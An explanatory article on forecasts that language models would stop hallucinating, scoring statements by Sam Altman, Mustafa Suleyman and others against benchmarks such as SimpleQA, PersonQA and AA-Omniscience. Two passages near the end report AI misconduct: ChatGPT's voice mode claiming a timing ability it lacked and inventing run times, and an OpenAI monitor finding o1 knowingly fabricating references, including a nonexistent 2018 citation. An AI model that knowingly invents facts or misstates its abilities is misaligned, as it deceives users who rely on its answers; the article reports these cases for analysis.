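# Forecasts that language models would stop hallucinating, and what happened

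## What hallucination is and how a forecast of its end can be scored

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model gives as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never took place or a wrong date of birth. Language models are the programs behind chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and they have hallucinated for as long as the public has used them. From 2023 on, company heads, researchers and commentators forecast that the problem would soon disappear, many of them within a year or two. Some expected the next flagship model (a developer's main new release, which it expects to be its best) to end it. Error rates then fell a great deal. It is harder to say whether any given forecast came true, because words like "fixed" and "largely eliminated" can mean different things, and the forecasters seldom defined them.

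Over the same years, forecasters were becoming known for the opposite mistake of underestimating how well language models would score on tests. It is puzzling that expectations were too low for test scores but too high for something as basic as not making things up.

### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model writes text one word, or part of a word, at a time. It uses everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next word, picks one (usually with an element of chance), adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next word a little better. The model learns to continue fluent language from examples that, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, are not labeled true or false.

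A language model learns spelling and closing brackets almost perfectly because they follow regular patterns, and mistakes in them disappear as models grow. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, but sentences about birthdays do, so a model that has learned the form of the sentence but not the date will still fill one in. The same process produces true and false sentences in the same assured tone, so a reader cannot tell them apart by style.

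In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; Kalai was born in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a wrong title and a wrong year, though the titles were plausible and in roughly the right field.

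A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or by answering "I don't know", and developers train for this after pretraining. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, declines by default. When a prompt contains a well-known name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, an internal signal for familiar names switches off this default and the model answers. The model declined to answer about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" signal, it answered, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The same error occurs without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. Training models to abstain has worked only in part. One reason is that most tests give points for a lucky guess and none for an abstention.

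### Three faults under one name

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. It later came to cover claims in summaries that the source did not support, and then fluent falsehoods in general. In their example of the disagreement, a model has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who works on question answering might not, because it is true.

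In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) limit the term "hallucination" to output that conflicts with the prompt or the model's training data. Under this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games. The distinction helps people who build models, because they can fix hallucination by having the model abstain more often, whereas outdated answers require newer information. But the forecasters were addressing the public, and the source of an error makes little difference to someone who reads a wrong answer. The fair standard for their forecasts is therefore the wider definition, which counts any false statement that a model presents as fact.

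The wide sense still includes several faults that can occur independently. One is inventing facts, typically in response to a closed-book question, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, without searching. Another is misreporting a document the user supplied. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that a company's revenue missed analysts' expectations, but the summary says it exceeded them. A third is making simple reasoning mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, where the correct answer is 1. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and answers from two other models went as high as 7. The question contains all the letters needed to answer it, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the error.

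A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 15 models did on a set of Google tests. OpenAI's o3 answered 57% of the closed-book questions correctly, but only 36% of its long answers about a supplied document passed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31% and 70%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) found a similar split among 14 models. Nearly all of them could find a stated fact in a document, but their scores for abstention and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right) ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast that "mistakes" would end could therefore come true for documents and fail for closed-book questions.

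### Right, wrong and abstained

When a factual question has one correct answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong, or abstain. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024)
used this scheme to grade the 4,326 short questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which they introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup, and the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may also have scored counts as wrong, despite the hedge.

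There are two ways to turn these counts into a hallucination rate. One divides the wrong answers by all questions, and the other divides them by the wrong answers plus the abstentions. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 50 right, abstains on 10 and gets 40 wrong. Its hallucination rate is 40/100, or 40%, by the first method and 40/(40 + 10), or 80%, by the second. The first rate is a user's chance of getting a wrong answer to a question from this set, while the second is how often the model makes something up when it lacks the answer.

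OpenAI's post measures wrong answers as a share of all questions. Artificial Analysis, which tests other companies' models, measures them in its benchmark AA-Omniscience as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula, which includes partly correct answers in the denominator. The SimpleQA results for the models below allow both calculations. Wei and colleagues published the results for the first three models, and OpenAI published those for the last two.

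| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong, among all questions | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 1% | 61% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 35% | 36% | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5% | 75% | 20% | 21% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 33% |

GPT-4o gave more right answers than either Claude model, but it almost never abstained, so it gave a wrong answer to nearly every question it didn't get right. The two later OpenAI models gave about the same number of right answers, but the newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave far fewer wrong ones because it abstained on half the questions.

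The two rates can move in opposite directions. A successor to the invented model might get 70 questions right, abstain on 3 and get 27 wrong. Its hallucination rate among all questions would fall from 40% to 27%, but its rate among the questions it did not get right would rise from 80% to 90% (27 of 30). The successor would rank below the original model on a leaderboard that uses the second rate, even though it gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

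OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in spring 2026, answered more questions correctly than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 but also hallucinated more, whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model did not get right. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%. At a slightly lower setting, its hallucination rate among questions it did not get right was 86%, against 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Artificial Analysis put accuracy at that lower setting at 56%, so GPT-5.5 answered about 38% of all questions wrong. For Claude Opus 4.7, the published scores imply about 46% right and 20% wrong.

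A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. In the standings of about September 2026 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1% of the questions not answered correctly. It is a very small model that must have abstained on almost every question it could not answer. On the revised question set of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The company's overall index now includes accuracy and hallucination rate as separate components, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

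### What a forecast needs

A forecast that hallucination will end needs a date, a threshold, a measure and a setting before anyone can score it. Most public forecasts lack at least two of these. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", as Nieman Lab reported. His forecast has an approximate date but doesn't specify a threshold, measure or setting.

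Forecasting sites did somewhat better. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) used GPT-4 at its release as the baseline and set a deadline of 30 June 2025. This gave the question a threshold and a date, but its headline didn't specify a measure or a setting. The community forecast was 80% when the question had 47 forecasters and had fallen to 10% by the time it had 65. The question resolved No.

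A threshold for wrong answers has to come with a minimum for questions attempted. Otherwise, the invented model could cut its 40 wrong answers to a fifth, or 8, by abstaining on 32 of those questions, without having learned anything. One commenter on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, proposed requiring at most about 3% wrong answers on SimpleQA, with more than half of the questions attempted.

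The choice of measure alone can determine whether a forecast is scored as correct. In the comments on Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, a trader compared a system that is right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% and otherwise abstains with one that is right 99% of the time and wrong 1%. The trader preferred the more cautious system. Both systems hallucinate on a tiny share of all questions, but as a share of the questions they don't answer correctly, the rates are 0.5% for the cautious system and 100% for the other.

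The main choice of setting is between closed-book answers and retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to answer from, as a chatbot does when it searches the web. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus got 31% of closed-book questions right and 73% of the questions for which it had a search tool, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63% and 64%. The two tests contain different questions, so the gaps do not cleanly measure what search adds, but they do show how much a verdict can depend on the setting. The creator of the 2028 question on Manifold eventually ruled that the whole product counts, including web search.

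### Three grades of "fixed"

The most modest reading of "fixed" is *clearly fewer errors*, meaning that a later model gives far fewer false answers than an earlier one on the same measure and in the same setting. Shane Orlick, president of the writing-software company Jasper, expected no more than this when he told Fortune (2023) that he did not know whether the technology would ever be perfect but that it would probably keep getting better. False answers fell from 75% of all questions with o4-mini to 26% with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which meets this grade regardless of how the newer model achieved it.

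A stricter reading is that errors have become *rare in ordinary use*. People asking everyday questions rarely get a false answer, though a determined tester can still provoke one. Benchmarks are hard to use as evidence for this reading because their makers pick questions that models get wrong. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong, and Cheng and colleagues dropped every closed-book question that any of five openly available models got right. Error rates on such sets are well above what most users see, so a high rate does not refute a claim about ordinary use.

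The strictest reading is *elimination*. The creator of the Manifold questions first said that a single copied prompt that elicited a hallucination would be enough for a No. After a commenter objected, the creator agreed that a 95% or 99% reduction from GPT-4 would be enough for a Yes, which is closer to "rare in ordinary use". Theorists disagree about whether elimination is possible. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, while OpenAI holds that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". By OpenAI's definition, a model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have eliminated hallucination,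 so elimination is worth forecasting only for a model that still answers most of what people ask it.

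## Sam Altman's 2023 forecast of a fix within two years

In June 2023, during a world tour, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman spoke at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi. Ganesh Bagler, a professor there, asked him about hallucinations. Bagler had spent years using AI systems, including a precursor of ChatGPT, to invent South Asian recipes such as new versions of biryani. He said hallucinations were perhaps still acceptable in ChatGPT but were a serious problem in recipes, where one made-up ingredient can ruin a dish.

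The longest quotation of Altman's answer is in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will…*, by the Associated Press reporter O'Brien (2023). Altman expected to get the problem "to a much, much better place" and thought it would take "a year and a half, two years. Something like that." He added, "But at that point we won't still talk about these." He also described a trade-off between creativity and perfect accuracy, and said the model would have to learn which of the two a user wants.

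Altman's answer contains a weak forecast and a strong one. The weak one, "a much, much better place", requires only clearly fewer errors, while the strong one, "we won't still talk about these", requires errors to be at least rare enough in ordinary use that people lose interest in them. Both were due between December 2024 and June 2025, eighteen months to two years after June 2023. Altman did not specify a measure or explain the timescale, and O'Brien described the reply as "optimism, if not an outright commitment".

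The remark about creativity limits the forecast slightly. An invented detail in a short story is not a hallucination, because the model does not present it as fact. Shane Orlick of Jasper, whose customers use language models to write marketing copy, even told O'Brien that hallucinations were "an added bonus", since they gave customers ideas they would not have had. But a model that learned when to be inventive and when to be accurate would not have solved Bagler's problem, because a new biryani recipe has to be both.

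### How the answer became a promise to "fix" it

Other reports of the session disagree about how much Altman promised. Basheer (2023), in *"We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem," Says Sam Altman*, published on 9 June, quoted him as saying "We will fix the hallucination problem; may take a year or two." On the same day, Paul (2023), in *AI hallucination problem is real, working to improve it*, condensed a Hindustan Times report in which Altman said only that "we're working to improve it" and gave no date for a fix. That version also garbles the trade-off by saying that OpenAI is balancing creativity and accuracy and "trying to minimise the latter", which would mean making ChatGPT less accurate.

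The forecast in the Associated Press article also lost its two-year timeframe when it was repeated. A week after the article appeared, Lazzaro (2023), in *Generative A.I.'s hallucination problem has companies contemplating if they want to…*, wrote that Altman thought the problem would "improve eventually".

O'Brien's wording is the best one to judge the forecast by, because it keeps the question, the date and the qualification together. It does not include the word "fix". Altman may have used that word elsewhere in the session, but Basheer's one-line quotation looks more like a condensed version of the same answer. The choice of wording affects the verdict, because readers of Basheer's headline could reasonably judge Altman on whether hallucinations were nearly eliminated, while readers of Lazzaro's summary could hold him to almost nothing.

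### What others said at the time

O'Brien also quoted less optimistic people, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who said, "This isn't fixable." Bender saw the problem as "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". Bender argued that language models are always making things up because they only select plausible next words, and that when the result happens to be true, "that is by chance". Bender said developers could tune models to be right more often, but the remaining errors would probably be about obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them.

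Bender's objection is compatible with the weak forecast and contradicts only the strong one. Its least convincing part is the claim that models are right only "by chance". Wei and colleagues tested whether models' confidence is related to their accuracy, partly by putting the same question to a model 100 times. In every model they tested, the answers it gave more often were more likely to be right, and for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, frequency and accuracy roughly matched. If true answers came by luck alone, an answer given 90 times would be no more likely to be right than one given 20 times. The models therefore carry some information about when they are right, but when asked to state their confidence as a percentage, they consistently overstated it.

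The view of Daniela Amodei, co-founder and president of Anthropic, was closer to Bender's than to Altman's. Amodei told O'Brien that every existing model hallucinated to some degree, and that because the models are designed to predict the next word, "there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately". Orlick did not expect an easy fix and was counting on companies like Google, whose search engine depends on getting facts right, to put resources into finding a fix. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had written in July that models could learn to tell fact from fiction "over time", and cited a 2022 OpenAI paper as promising. Altman told the Delhi audience, to laughter, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth did, but of these people only he gave a date for a fix.

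### The two tests

OpenAI published hallucination scores several times during those two years, mostly in the system cards it releases with new models to describe their testing and risks. The scores below come from SimpleQA and PersonQA, two sets of closed-book questions.

SimpleQA is a public set of short questions about obscure facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and on what date Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold. About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people. Wei and colleagues had two people answer each question independently and kept it only if they agreed. A third person then answered a random 1,000 of the questions, and the disagreements suggested that around 3% of the full set were faulty, for example because reputable sources gave different dates. No model can therefore be expected to score 100%.

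Each question had to trip up OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. This puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage if it shares their gaps, and could make later models look more improved than they are. Wei and colleagues were somewhat reassured that Anthropic's Claude models also scored poorly, which suggests that the questions are hard for models in general.

Much less is public about PersonQA. OpenAI describes it as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted in April that it is an internal benchmark and that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details. Outsiders cannot rerun it or judge how hard it is.

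The table gives OpenAI's results for five of the models it released or updated around the window. The GPT-4o row and the first o1 row come from the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), published on 5 December 2024, just as the window opened. GPT-4.5's PersonQA scores come from its system card (OpenAI, 2025), published in February 2025, and its SimpleQA scores come from the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025). The remaining rows come from the o3 and o4-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025), published that April. Wrong answers are a share of all questions. Abstentions are the remainder after right and wrong answers, which assumes that OpenAI counts PersonQA the same way as SimpleQA.

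| Model | SimpleQA: right | abstained | wrong | PersonQA: right | abstained | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 1% | 61% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| o1, December 2024 | 47% | 9% | 44% | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 63% | under 1% | 37% | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| o1, April 2025 | 47% | 9% | 44% | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| o3, April 2025 | 49% | 0% | 51% | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 20% | 1% | 79% | 36% | 16% | 48% |

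GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 answer straight away. The other three are reasoning models, which OpenAI trains to work through a problem at length before they answer. Two rows for o1 are necessary because OpenAI retested the live version in April, and by then it abstained more often on PersonQA. (OpenAI later published a slightly better SimpleQA result for o4-mini, with 75% wrong.)

The February card's PersonQA result for GPT-4o looks like a mistake. It lists the model at 28% right and 52% wrong, compared with 50% and 30% in the December card. OpenAI labeled it as the most recent public update of GPT-4o, but the numbers are identical to the December card's numbers for GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller model. GPT-4.5 cut wrong answers by almost two thirds compared with the February figures, but by only a little over one third compared with the December figures.

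### Was it "a much, much better place"?

GPT-4.5 clearly hallucinated less than GPT-4o. It gave wrong answers to 37% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 61% for GPT-4o, and to 19% of PersonQA questions, compared with 30%. Both rates fell by nearly two fifths. But "much, much better" overstates the improvement, because GPT-4.5 still answered more than a third of SimpleQA questions wrongly.

The comparison starts from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, almost a year after Altman spoke, so it misses any earlier progress. On the other hand, few people used GPT-4.5, the model with the 37% rate. OpenAI described it as very large, expensive to run and "not a replacement for GPT‑4o", and offered it first to Pro subscribers and developers.

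GPT-4.5 did better because it knew more, which OpenAI credited to its larger scale, but it was no more willing to abstain. Of the SimpleQA questions each model failed to get right, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to 98%, rather than abstaining, and GPT-4.5 to 99%. Only o1 did noticeably better, at 83%. The weak forecast was therefore right about the direction, and arguably about the size, if the measure is a user's chance of getting a false answer, but it was wrong if the measure is how often a model invents an answer when it does not know.

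### The rise with o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, two months before Altman's two years were up, o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more on PersonQA than o1 had. The press reported rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, which match the system card. The rate doubled from o1 to o3 if o1's score is taken as 16%, but the increase is smaller if measured from the previous December, when o1 hallucinated on 20% of the questions.

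OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. In the April test, o1 attempted 63 of every 100 PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, which fits OpenAI's explanation. But the share of attempted answers that were right fell from 75% to 64%, so o3 was also less reliable when it answered. This would be expected if o3 attempted questions that o1 had left unanswered, and those questions were harder.

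o4-mini gave three times as many wrong answers as o1, but it also gave fewer right ones, which a greater readiness to answer cannot explain. OpenAI's explanation is that o4-mini is a smaller model, and smaller models know less about the world. This makes the comparison with o1 misleading, and a fairer one is with the earlier small model o1-mini, which answered 20% of PersonQA questions correctly and 27% incorrectly in the December card. From o1-mini to o4-mini, attempts rose from 47 to 84 per 100 questions, and right and wrong answers both rose by roughly four fifths. Each model was right on about 43% of the questions it attempted, so the difference was that o4-mini abstained much less often.

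None of this explains why training made the models more likely to answer. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the results. It also pointed out that the effect was small on SimpleQA, where o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, leaving little room for an increase. Even there, o3 answered 51% of all questions incorrectly, seven percentage points more than o1 but ten fewer than GPT-4o.

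Willison found the PersonQA change interesting but doubted that it deserved "dozens of headlines" about o3 and o4-mini hallucinating more than their predecessors. His objection is fair, because the change was in one score on a private test. But the headlines still count against Altman's forecast that nobody would be talking about hallucination.

### Did people stop talking about it?

Language models were still hallucinating in June 2025, the last month of Altman's two-year window. On 4 June, the news site Axios published *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), which concluded that eliminating hallucinations "may be a forever problem". Even an interviewee who thought people should be using AI twice as much advised them to "trust, but verify". He or she expected reasoning models like o3 to hallucinate more because they make more attempts at an answer.

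OpenAI was still talking about hallucinations too. It promoted GPT-4.5 at launch as hallucinating less, and wrote in both its December and February system cards that hallucinations needed more work, particularly in fields such as chemistry that its tests did not cover. The Metaculus question on whether hallucinations would fall fivefold from GPT-4's level resolved No. It closed at the end of the month in which Altman's window ended.

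Altman's forecast clearly failed by his own standard, because people were still discussing the problem. Errors may nevertheless have become rare in ordinary use, since scores on deliberately hard questions cannot rule that out.

### The timer that did not exist

Almost three years after his Delhi forecast, Altman gave another estimate that could easily be mistaken for a renewal of the first. In spring 2026 he appeared on the podcast Mostly Human, in the episode *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*. The host, Laurie Segall, played him a viral TikTok video in which a user known as Husk asks ChatGPT's voice mode to time a one-mile run. According to CleanTechnica's *AI Keeps Claiming To Know Stuff It Doesn't*, Husk stopped after a few seconds, and ChatGPT reported a time of more than ten minutes.

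Altman called it "a known issue" and said, "Maybe another year before something like that works well." Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It'll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start a Timer* reported that he said the voice model could not start a timer or keep track of time, and that he promised to "add the intelligence into the voice models". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* gave the same account on 10 April 2026. Husk then played Altman's remarks to ChatGPT, which replied that some voice models might lack the ability but that it had it. Husk asked it to time another mile and declared the mile finished almost at once. ChatGPT reported a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

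CleanTechnica treated this as one more case of AI making things up when it does not know the answer, but that explains only half of what went wrong. The voice model also lacked access to a clock, which is an ordinary engineering problem. The length of Husk's run was not in the training data, and neither more knowledge nor better reasoning could have supplied it. The hallucination was that ChatGPT gave a time anyway and claimed an ability it lacked. OpenAI could have fixed that without building a timer, by training the model to reply that it could not time a run.

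The same combination had turned up in o1, which had no access to web search when OpenAI tested it. OpenAI used an automated monitor to look for deception in about 100,000 of the model's responses. In 43 of them, the written reasoning contained evidence that o1 was aware it was making up information. Most of these cases involved requests for articles, books or other references that o1 could not easily check without search, though it could have told users that it was unable to look anything up. In one, a user asked for papers on X-ray detectors, and o1 supplied a full citation to a 2018 journal article that OpenAI could not find.

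Altman's "maybe another year" was an estimate of when a product would gain the missing tool, so it should not count as a second forecast that hallucination would end. The estimate runs until about April 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, a voice model that can listen, speak and coordinate tasks at the same time (Rao, 2026, *ChatGPT Voice can now supercharge your desktop tasks*). Running a timer during a conversation requires much the same ability.

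## The forecasts that hallucination would be largely gone by 2025

Like Altman, Mustafa Suleyman put a date on the end of hallucination in June 2023. Suleyman, chief executive of the chatbot company Inflection AI, posted on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He called this "a big deal" and thought its implications "far more profound" than the threat of models "getting things a bit wrong today". As the critic Gary Marcus recalls, Reid Hoffman, who co-founded Inflection with Suleyman and others, said the problem would be solved within three months.

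Both men received offers to bet on their forecasts. Neither bet went ahead, but the negotiations over Suleyman's produced a number, which Altman's forecast never had.

### Twenty percent

*AI gets accurate*, Crovitz's piece for Nieman Lab's collection of predictions for 2024, gives the fullest account of the exchange. Suleyman's post, as Crovitz quotes it, gave no reasons. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former senior Google executive who had founded the search engine Neeva, asked him to elaborate and perhaps "point to relevant papers". Ramaswamy added that a model's output is only as good as its input. Crovitz quotes no reply from Suleyman, so readers can't check the reasoning behind his forecast, only whether it came true.

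The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, "Bet?" Marcus, a scientist and writer who taught for many years at New York University, said he had already offered $25,000 and was waiting for a reply. He later pointed out to his followers that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model "still goofs 20% of the time". He wrote that nobody could accept a provider of news, biography or medical information that made things up a fifth of the time, and that if the big companies could do no better, the law should hold them responsible for every error.

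The 20% figure comes from Marcus alone, and he was Suleyman's opponent. If he reported it correctly, the forecast is much easier to score. "Of the time" most naturally means a share of all questions, not of the questions a model fails to get right. But the definition sets no minimum number of questions a model must attempt, so Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, roughly met it on SimpleQA by declining to answer three quarters of the questions.

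"By 2025" could also mean either before 1 January 2025, about eighteen months after the post, or before the end of 2025. Crovitz seems to have taken the first, stricter meaning, since he hoped that developers would spend 2024 eliminating false claims or at least reducing them.

On the strict reading, whether the forecast came true depends on the test. OpenAI's o1, which left preview in December 2024, reached the 20% line on PersonQA but was wrong more than twice as often on SimpleQA. GPT-4o, which most ChatGPT users had at the time, did not reach it on either test. Hallucinations were still far from "largely eliminated" in any normal sense. Suleyman's forecast has a better chance of being right if the deadline is the end of 2025.

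Suleyman moved to Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business, including the assistant Copilot, and his later statements were more modest. In *Agents of action*, a forecast for 2025, he expected that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" that year and would start to do things on people's behalf. "More accurate" requires only clearly fewer errors, whereas he had earlier expected errors to be mostly gone by 2025.

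In December 2025, when the forecast's deadline was expiring even on a generous reading, Bloomberg (2025) asked him whether he had used AI to book tickets or buy a gift. "It can do it. It doesn't always get it right," he said of Copilot Actions, a feature that clicks and types in a web browser for the user. He explained that it was still experimental and not generally available, but said he found it magical when it worked. His answer shows that mistakes were still holding back a product he was responsible for, but because a wrong click is not a hallucination, it does not retract his 2023 forecast.

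### Three months

It is harder to establish exactly what Hoffman forecast. In AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent skeptic doubles down*, an interview published on 29 May 2025, Marcus said that in 2023 Hoffman "bet me any amount of money" that hallucinations would go away within three months. Marcus said he offered $100,000 and Hoffman "wouldn't take the bet".

The offer to bet was refused, so there was no wager. The account comes from the man it favors, who recalled the exchange about two years later, and AFP did not include Hoffman's side. Hoffman may have been speaking loosely or about some narrower problem. Taken at face value, his forecast came due by March 2024 at the latest, and it failed. GPT-4o, released two months later, still got most SimpleQA questions wrong.

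Hoffman's refusal to bet is weak evidence about what he believed. Wealthy people turn down bets for many reasons, including the trouble of settling terms. Agreeing on terms would have been hard here because "go away" is even vaguer than "largely eliminated".

### Why an outsider found it plausible

Crovitz is a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal and co-chief executive of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. He predicted that models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024. The word "begin" made his forecast hard to prove wrong, but unlike Suleyman, he gave reasons for it.

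Crovitz's first reason was commercial. He argued that social media companies can profit from false posts that hold people's attention, whereas AI developers earn much of their money by licensing models to companies and governments that insist on trustworthy information. His second reason was that the tools already existed. Microsoft had licensed NewsGuard's ratings of news sources and its catalog of false claims for Copilot, which as a result often cited highly rated sources and identified known falsehoods as false. Crovitz had an interest in this argument because his company, NewsGuard, sold these tools.

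The argument about incentives was sound but incomplete. Developers did work on the problem, but buyers' demand for reliable answers doesn't make them technically possible by a given date. The argument about tools depended on a diagnosis that fits only some errors. When NewsGuard prompted ChatGPT and Google's Bard with a sample of false news claims, the models spread them 80% to 98% of the time. Crovitz's main example was a website's story about the suicide of a nonexistent psychiatrist who had supposedly treated the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The site had apparently used AI to rewrite a satirical article from 2010, and Iranian government broadcasters then repeated the story.

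In cases like these, the model repeats an existing falsehood. A list of known falsehoods can catch that kind of error, but not the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 made up for Adam Kalai, because nobody had ever published them. Better input, which both Crovitz and Ramaswamy had in mind, addresses repeated falsehoods but does little when a model makes up information it lacks.

### What the crowds expected

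Suleyman's optimism was not unusual that month. The Metaculus question about a fivefold reduction from GPT-4's level opened on 12 June 2023. Its forecasters, hobbyists and professionals with no product to sell, also began optimistic, though they later turned pessimistic. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus computes the baseline score as 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened, so a forecast of 50% earns zero. The community scored −85.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 28% for No, the actual outcome, and about 72% for Yes.

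By 2025 optimism had faded. On Manifold, where the price of a share serves as the crowd's probability, the market on whether hallucinations would be "a fixed problem" by the end of 2025 stood at about 5% in June and 8% in November. A small rise so close to the deadline is odd if nothing had been fixed. Traders were most likely betting partly on how the market's creator would rule, since the creator had already relaxed the criteria once after an objection.

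The low price contradicts Suleyman less directly than it seems to, because the market's standard was stricter than his. If GPT-4 was wrong on SimpleQA about as often as GPT-4o, the 95% reduction that the market's creator had agreed to accept would mean wrong answers to about 3% of the questions. Suleyman's standard was 20%, so a trader could consistently have bet against "a fixed problem" and in favor of his forecast.

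### The end of 2025

Artificial Analysis published the first results of its AA-Omniscience benchmark on 16 November 2025, six weeks before the generous deadline. Jackson and colleagues built it from 6,000 questions on 42 economically important topics, using authoritative academic and industry sources. The benchmark has three measures, which are accuracy, a hallucination rate and an overall index from −100 to 100. The index is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so abstaining neither adds nor subtracts points. A model that answers every question and gets half of them right scores zero, as does one that never answers.

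According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates more than three times Haiku's, or above 84%. Each rate is a percentage of only the questions the model did not get right, so these rates cannot be compared directly with Suleyman's 20%.

The index score is the percentage of questions a model got right minus the percentage it got wrong, so both percentages can be calculated from the score and the hallucination rate. The Decoder reported that only four of the 40 models tested had a positive score, led by Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 13 and Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. If Claude 4.1 Opus got *R*% of the questions right, its hallucination rate of 48% means that it answered 48% of the rest wrong. Then *R* − 0.48 × (100 − *R*) = 4.8, which gives about 36% right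 and 31% wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored below zero, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. With a hallucination rate of 28%, it must have got less than 22% of the questions right and more than about 22% wrong.

Even the most cautious model of November 2025 narrowly missed Suleyman's threshold. None of the others can have met it, because they all had hallucination rates of at least 48%. At that rate, a model has to answer more than 58% of the questions correctly to keep its wrong answers under 20%, and Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model at the time, got 56% right in later standings.

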